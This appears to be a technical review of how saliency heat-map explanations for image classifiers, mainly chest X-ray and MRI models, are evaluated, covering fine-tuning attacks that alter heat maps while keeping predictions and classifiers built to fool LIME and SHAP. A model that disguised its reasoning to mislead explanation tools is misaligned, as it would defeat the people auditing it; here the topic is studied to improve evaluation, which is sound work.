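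Earlier work offers some indirect support. Heo and colleagues built pictures containing both an elephant and a firetruck, and fine-tuned photo classifiers to swap the two explanations, so that the heat map for "elephant" would highlight the truck. When they trained against LRP, the swap succeeded on about 95% of test images with VGG19, an older convolutional network, and on about a third with ResNet50, but on none with DenseNet121. They tested no transformers, and they suspect that their threshold for success was too strict for DenseNet. Still, DenseNets may be unusually hard to manipulate, in which case the contrast would be weaker evidence about transformers in general.

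Model size is another possible explanation. Cedro and Chlebus count 18.1 million parameters in DenseNet-201 and 85.5 million in a base-sized ViT, and a model with more parameters has more ways to change its heat maps while keeping its predictions the same.

Baniecki's team fitted a linear regression to the gap on each image to separate the effects of model architecture, explanation method and initial weights. The baseline is DenseNet with vanilla gradients and random initial weights, and each change from it adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For mass accuracy, the baseline gap is 0.024. Switching to ViT adds 0.031 and switching to Swin-ViT adds 0.058, while Integrated Gradients adds 0.026, SmoothGrad adds 0.038 and LRP subtracts 0.044.

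An explanation method's effect varies by architecture, but the regression adds the same fixed amount for a method on every architecture. For a randomly initialized DenseNet with Integrated Gradients, it predicts 0.024 + 0.026 = 0.050, more than three times the measured 0.014. For Swin-ViT with SmoothGrad, it predicts 0.120, well below the measured 0.174. Integrated Gradients was harder to manipulate than vanilla gradients on DenseNet but easier on both transformers. A general ranking of explanation methods by robustness would therefore be misleading, which supports the paper's case for evaluating the model and the explanation method together.

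The result for SmoothGrad appears to contradict Heo and colleagues, who found it harder to fool than methods that use a single gradient. But Heo's team fine-tuned their network against the plain gradient and checked whether SmoothGrad's maps also changed, whereas Baniecki's team fine-tuned against SmoothGrad itself. Averaging over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, may protect against an attack aimed at another method but do little against a direct one.

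### A small R can mean a weak attack

Baniecki and colleagues don't recommend choosing LRP as the most robust method, even though the table shows it with the smallest R for every architecture. They acknowledge that fine-tuning for LRP "performed poorly", and it failed to converge for the randomly initialized Swin-ViT, so that cell has no result.

The ViT copies fine-tuned to misalign their LRP explanations had AUCs of 0.503 and 0.490, about the same as guessing, yet R was at most 0.013. The fine-tuning destroyed the model's ability to classify but barely changed where the heatmaps were concentrated.

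Heo and colleagues fooled LRP on between 26.6% and 99.9% of images, depending on the network and on how they wanted to change the heat map. They trained networks directly against LRP to make its heat maps uninformative, rather than to swap two explanations. They also used different rules for passing relevance backwards, and drew the maps at a late layer, which they found easier to manipulate than pixel-level maps. Baniecki's version divides by each neuron's total input plus one millionth. If the inputs nearly cancel out, the result can be enormous, which may have made training unstable. This is a guess, because Baniecki's team doesn't diagnose the problem. They only suggest using a version of LRP designed for transformers, and the lack of one wouldn't explain the near-zero results for DenseNet.

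The same problem affects every row of the table. The paper defines R using the copies that minimize the two losses, but computes it from the copies produced by 25 passes of fine-tuning, with the same *α* for all pipelines. A longer or better-tuned attack might have found a larger gap. A large R is therefore good evidence that a pipeline is vulnerable, but a small R is much weaker evidence that it's safe.

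### Does pre-training help?

Baniecki and colleagues write that pre-training on RadImageNet improves robustness, citing its negative regression coefficients for both scores. But for mass accuracy the coefficient is −0.003, with a p-value of 0.15, so by the usual standard the data are compatible with no effect. Across the 11 pipelines in the table with results for both starting points, the average R for mass accuracy was also nearly the same, at 0.060 with random initial weights and 0.061 with pre-training.

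The coefficient for rank accuracy is −0.019 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻²⁶). The average R fell from 0.066 to 0.051, but this improvement comes entirely from two pipelines, Swin-ViT with SmoothGrad (0.243 to 0.101) and Swin-ViT with Integrated Gradients (0.183 to 0.100). The average R of the other nine pipelines rose slightly. It rose for ViT with three of the four explanation methods, all except LRP.

The p-value is tiny because the analysis treats each image as a separate piece of evidence. The validation set contains 537 positive labels for the nine findings, so every pipeline can contribute hundreds of data points, but all its points for a given finding depend on the same two fine-tuned copies. If one of those copies turned out unusually well, hundreds of gaps could shift together. All the copies also come from six trained models, three pre-trained and three not, and comparing three models with three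 others can't justify that much confidence. The same objection applies to the p-values for architecture, though the pattern in the table is more consistent there.

It is hard to tell from one seed how much luck is involved. Watson and colleagues had already found that retraining with another seed detectably changes explanations. Average scores may be steadier. Cedro and Chlebus trained 11 models on three seeds each, and the standard deviation of average rank accuracy was 0.02 or less for vanilla gradients and Integrated Gradients. If R varies by a similar amount, luck can't explain the 0.243, but it could easily explain many of the smaller differences in the table. R could vary more, though, because fine-tuning against a heat map may well be less stable than ordinary training.

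Their study also gives little reason to expect pre-training to help in general. It measures mask agreement after normal training, not R, but pre-trained models scored higher in 15 of 60 comparisons. Models trained from scratch matched or beat them in another 15, and the other 30 showed no significant difference.

The conclusion about pre-training depends on which score is used, even though mass and rank accuracy usually agree (their correlation across images was 0.89 for the aligned copies and 0.87 for the misaligned ones). Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) show in *Unpacking the Evaluators* that such choices can matter a good deal. They scored heat maps against four versions of each mask: the full region, its boundary, a bounding box and a point. On chest CT scans, switching from raw heat maps to thresholded ones changed which version scored best for three of the four explanation methods.

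### Is a small R desirable?

An explanation method that ignored the model and traced the edges in the X-ray would produce identical heat maps for both copies. R would be exactly 0, and the pipeline would count as perfectly robust, though its explanations would contain no information about the model. Heo and colleagues cite earlier tests that make this plausible. In those tests, the explanations from some popular methods hardly changed when researchers randomized the model's weights.

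But a faithful method could have a large R. If the two copies came to rely on different parts of the image, their heat maps *should* differ, and a large R doesn't show whether that happened or only the heat maps changed.

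## Does closer agreement with experts make an explanation more truthful?

Baniecki and colleagues fine-tune models toward expert masks to find out how much a score can change. Other researchers do much the same to improve a model, hoping that correcting its heat map will stop it from relying on the wrong part of the image.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried this on sugar beet leaves. Their network told healthy from diseased tissue with 99% accuracy on images that record many wavelengths of light. This accuracy was suspicious because only about half of the diseased samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM showed that the network was using the agar, the gel under the leaf samples.

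In their method, a person marks the irrelevant regions and the network trains again with a penalty for using them. Leaving out some weighting terms, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda \sum_d \Big(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_d}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_k\Big)^2$$

Here *h_d* is a value in the network's last convolutional grid, *A_d* is 1 if that value lies in a marked region and 0 otherwise, *ŷ_k* is the predicted probability of class *k*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if a small change in a marked region would change the prediction a lot. Grad-CAM also uses gradients at this layer, so the penalty tends to lower the heatmap's values in the marked regions.

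Accuracy fell to 95%, but the team also ran a more informative test, replacing the background of the test images with a uniform average value. With one choice of average, the original network dropped to 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, while the corrected network scored 82%. With another, the original scored 81% and the corrected network 87%. This test involves no heat map, so it is good evidence that the correction changed what the network relied on. On ordinary color images of the leaves, however, the team couldn't fully remove the network's reliance on the background.

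Baniecki and colleagues cite work by Schramowski's team as showing that explanations can change "without any drop in model performance". That slightly overstates the result. When Schramowski's team corrected a photo classifier that had been recognizing horses by a source tag in the corner, its accuracy fell from 78% to 73%.

Baniecki and colleagues conclude from this and other work that mask agreement is a fair way to judge a model but not an explanation method. They see a heat map as a proxy for understanding the model. If the proxy is good, poor overlap shows that the model uses features an expert wouldn't. The argument seems right, but it depends on the heat map being faithful, and their own fine-tuning experiment gives a reason to doubt that. They hope practitioners will use the "best-performing explanation methods" to check models, which requires a way to identify those methods.

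Training against a heat map makes the problem worse, because the model may learn to satisfy that explanation method. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) also trains image classifiers toward supplied masks, but it sensibly scores the results with explanation methods that the training didn't use. One of these is RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. The paper also compares its method with training that uses the same masks only to alter the images, for example by removing backgrounds. Schramowski and colleagues had found that such alterations can work well. On small pictures of clothing with misleading decoy pixels, adding copies of the training images with the decoys randomized raised test accuracy from 48% to 85%, as did the heat-map penalty.

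### Better overlap, but no clear gain in faithfulness

The most direct later evidence comes from a study of brain scans, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Amrin Akter and colleagues measured mask agreement and faithfulness before and after a change in training. They don't cite Baniecki and colleagues, so they seem to have reached a similar concern independently.

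The dataset contained 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, and each slice showed one of three types of tumor. One network was trained in the usual way. The other was also trained to produce consistent Grad-CAM heat maps. If a scan was flipped or cropped, its heat map had to flip or crop with it, while staying distinct from the maps for other scans. Neither network was trained on the tumor masks.

To measure faithfulness, the team used three tests that change the image and track the probability the network gives to a class:

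- **Deletion** removes pixels from hottest to coolest. If the heat map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.
- **Insertion** starts from a baseline image, such as a blank one, and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.
- **Region removal** divides the image into patches (70 here), ranks them by average heat, and removes them in that order. The team scored this so that higher is better.

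Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, and a network gives the right diagnosis a probability of 0.9, mostly because of A. One heat map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and deleting them in that order leaves probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Another ranks them D, C, B, A, which leaves 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The areas under the two curves are 0.275 and 0.725, so the first map is clearly better at showing which patches the network relies on. But if a radiologist had outlined D, the second map would agree more closely with the outline.

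| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Hit rate | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Mask agreement improved for all three tumor types, but the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the standard deviation across the five data splits (0.06 to 0.07), so they could easily be noise.

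The disagreement may also have arisen because both areas depend on the network's confidence as well as on the heat map. If consistency training made the network 0.05 more confident on every partly covered scan, insertion and deletion would each rise by 0.05, as they did. Akter and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it suggests that these scores are better for comparing heat maps of one network than for comparing two networks.

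Better overlap is also hard to trust on this dataset. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier can distinguish these tumor types using information outside the tumor, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows. For pituitary tumors, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, yet the heatmap's hottest point fell inside the tumor less than 13% of the time. If a network identifies those tumors from the surrounding anatomy, moving the heat into the tumor would make the explanation less truthful.

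This is one study of one dataset, one network architecture (ResNet-50), one explanation method and one random seed. Some training crops kept as little as 8% of the scan, so they may have cut out the tumor. The team also didn't measure whether the heat maps became more consistent. The results show that mask agreement can clearly improve without a clear gain in faithfulness, but they don't show how often this happens.

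### What should replace a removed pixel?

Deletion and insertion don't rely on the radiologist's opinion, but a pixel can't simply be left out of an image. The researcher has to replace it with something, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several choices on breast MRI. They used a vision transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and deleted patches either in the order given by different explanation methods or in random order. When they filled the deleted patches with a shade far darker than any in the scans, the area under the curve was 0.355 for random order and between 0.346 and 0.358 for the explanation methods, so no method was clearly better than chance by this test.

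They then used attention masking, which makes the transformer leave a patch out of its computations. Random order now scored 0.512, and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (which follows the transformer's attention from layer to layer), both scored 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. That seems a little strong for the top of the ranking, since these two methods were the best under all four replacements and only swapped places by tiny margins. A bad replacement can also hide almost all of the difference between a useful heat map and a random one, which is more worrying than the changes in ranking.

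Attention masking works only on transformers, and the transformer tested was right on just 57% of test scans. The team also found that Grad-CAM's advantage depended on computing a separate map for each diagnosis. When they averaged its maps over the three diagnoses, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, so it is not quite fair to compare Grad-CAM's separate maps with a method that produces one map for all diagnoses.

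Biecek, who co-wrote the paper on expert masks, has since co-written *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which offers a fix that also works on other networks. It starts from the problem that a black patch also carries information. If a classifier has to distinguish black cats from white cats, covering part of a black cat with a black patch may make it *more* confident that the cat is black. Chest X-rays could have a similar problem, because air looks dark on them and a black patch might resemble a collapsed lung.

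Zhu and colleagues instead fill the gap with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic images step by step. They keep the pixels that the heat map ranks highest, fill the rest with noise, and repeatedly adjust the filled area in the direction

$$\nabla_x \log P(x) - \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x)$$

The first term makes the image more realistic. The second pushes the image away from the class *y* that the classifier predicted, so that the diffusion model doesn't draw a new black cat. This second term starts only after the image is fairly realistic, because the classifier's gradients are not very informative on noise. The team then measures how confident the classifier remains. A good heat map keeps confidence high even when few of the original pixels are left.

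They tested this with 11 explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On the same ResNet-50, a detector meant to separate altered images from normal ones had an AUC of 0.90 with ordinary deletion and insertion but only 0.69 with the diffusion fill. Confidence also fell more steadily with the diffusion fill as pixels disappeared. For Integrated Gradients, a measure of this steadiness rose from 0.22 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfectly steady fall.

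These results show that the images are more realistic and the curves smoother, but not that the method ranks explanation methods correctly. Some of the smoothness may come from the push against the predicted class, which acts on a larger area as more pixels disappear. The method also takes a few seconds per image for each masking step and needs a diffusion model suited to the data. The one used here was trained on ImageNet photographs, so a hospital would need another for X-rays.

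Such tests would probably catch the manipulation that Baniecki and colleagues describe if fine-tuning changed only the heat map. Deleting the pixels that the new map ranks highest should then hurt the prediction little more than deleting random pixels, much as Heo and colleagues found with their altered photo classifiers. If fine-tuning also changed what the model relied on, the new map should pass, and rightly. Nobody has run this test on the fine-tuned X-ray models. The safest approach would be to compare different heat maps on the same copy of the model, since the two copies may differ in confidence.

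### Data with a known answer

Another option is to build images for which researchers can find out what the model used. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend an earlier dataset of computer-drawn birds called FunnyBirds. Each bird has parts such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the combination of parts determines its class. Because the computer drew the bird, it can remove the wings and show exactly what was behind them. The importance of part *j* is the resulting drop in the model's output:

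$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here *x ∖ S_j* is the same image without that part. In FunnyBirds, the training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is similar to images the network was trained on.

Baniecki and colleagues warn that a model may not use the features that designers build into synthetic data. This approach largely avoids this problem because it derives the ground truth by intervening on the trained model, so if the network ignores the wings, their importance is zero.

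Miró-Nicolau's team tested nine explanation methods on bird silhouettes, on time series made from their outlines, and on tables of numbers. No method did well throughout, and on the silhouettes, different scores ranked the methods in contradictory ways. On a similarity score where 1 is perfect, Integrated Gradients tied for best at 0.380, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an input, came last at 0.293. On a score for separating important from unimportant pixels, where 0.5 is chance, LIME came first at 0.932 and Integrated Gradients got 0.510. Researchers who know the correct explanation therefore still have to choose how to measure closeness to it.

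The definition of importance can also favor a particular method. For the tables, the team lowered each number by one hundredth of its range and recorded the change in output. This is nearly a gradient calculation, so the plain gradient method's score of 0.980 there is unsurprising. Removing one part at a time can also miss parts that the network uses. If the beak and the wings are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero importance.

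You couldn't tell from a good score on birds that someone had tampered with a particular X-ray model, but synthetic data would be good for studying such tampering. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a bird classifier, one to move the heat onto the wings and the other to move it off them. They could then remove the wings to see whether the copies' reliance on them had also changed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues didn't try this.

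### Judging explanations by what they predict

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to expert masks because a fixed mask defines the same correct explanation for every model, regardless of what each model used. Baniecki and colleagues make much the same objection. Rawal, Fu and colleagues also object to perturbation tests, because a model's behavior on artificial inputs may be a poor guide to its behavior on real ones.

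Their alternative, AXE, uses only real data. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the other cases most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's predictions for those neighbors to guess what the model predicted for the original case. The AXE score is the share of these guesses that are right.

For example, suppose a model predicts 1 whenever the first of two features is positive and ignores the second. If an explanation correctly identifies the first feature, nearly all the neighbors will share the original case's prediction, and the guess will be right. If it identifies the second, the neighbors' predictions will be a mix of 0s and 1s, and the guess will be right only about half the time.

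Rawal's team tested AXE on models built to deceive LIME and SHAP. The models used race or gender to make predictions about credit and crime, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so those methods attributed the predictions to a harmless feature. The researchers wrote explanations by hand that named either the protected feature or a decoy, and checked which scored higher. AXE gave the true explanation the higher score in all 10 setups. On one credit model, the true explanation scored 1.000 and the decoy 0.680. Two perturbation measures, which slightly alter the features ranked most or least important and record how much the prediction changes, failed in 3 and 7 of the 10 setups, respectively.

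Those failures are a warning for anyone checking the X-ray models. A vanilla gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, so the same fine-tuning might also distort the results of a test that uses tiny changes. Removing whole regions of the image is probably safer.

But AXE also has a limitation: it checks whether a feature *predicts* the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the thought experiment where every fracture X-ray carries an "R", the fracture predicts the network's output as well as the letter. If AXE treated the letter and the fracture as two features, it would give both explanations the top score, although the network uses only the letter. The decoys in Rawal's experiments were evidently less predictive than race or gender. A decoy that closely tracked race could have scored about as well as race.

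Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply the same idea to groups of models that make similar predictions, like those in the X-ray experiment, and report the same results on the deceptive models. They argue that explanations should reveal when such models work differently inside, but AXE can help with this only if the models' predictions differ somewhere in the data.

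Nobody has tried AXE on the manipulated X-ray models, and its tests so far have used only tabular data. Adapting it to images would be hard, because the same pixel can show a rib in one patient and lung in another. It might still flag a heat map that highlights an area with no bearing on the prediction. But if the two fine-tuned copies made identical predictions on every X-ray, AXE would give any particular heat map the same score for both, even if they relied on different parts of the image.
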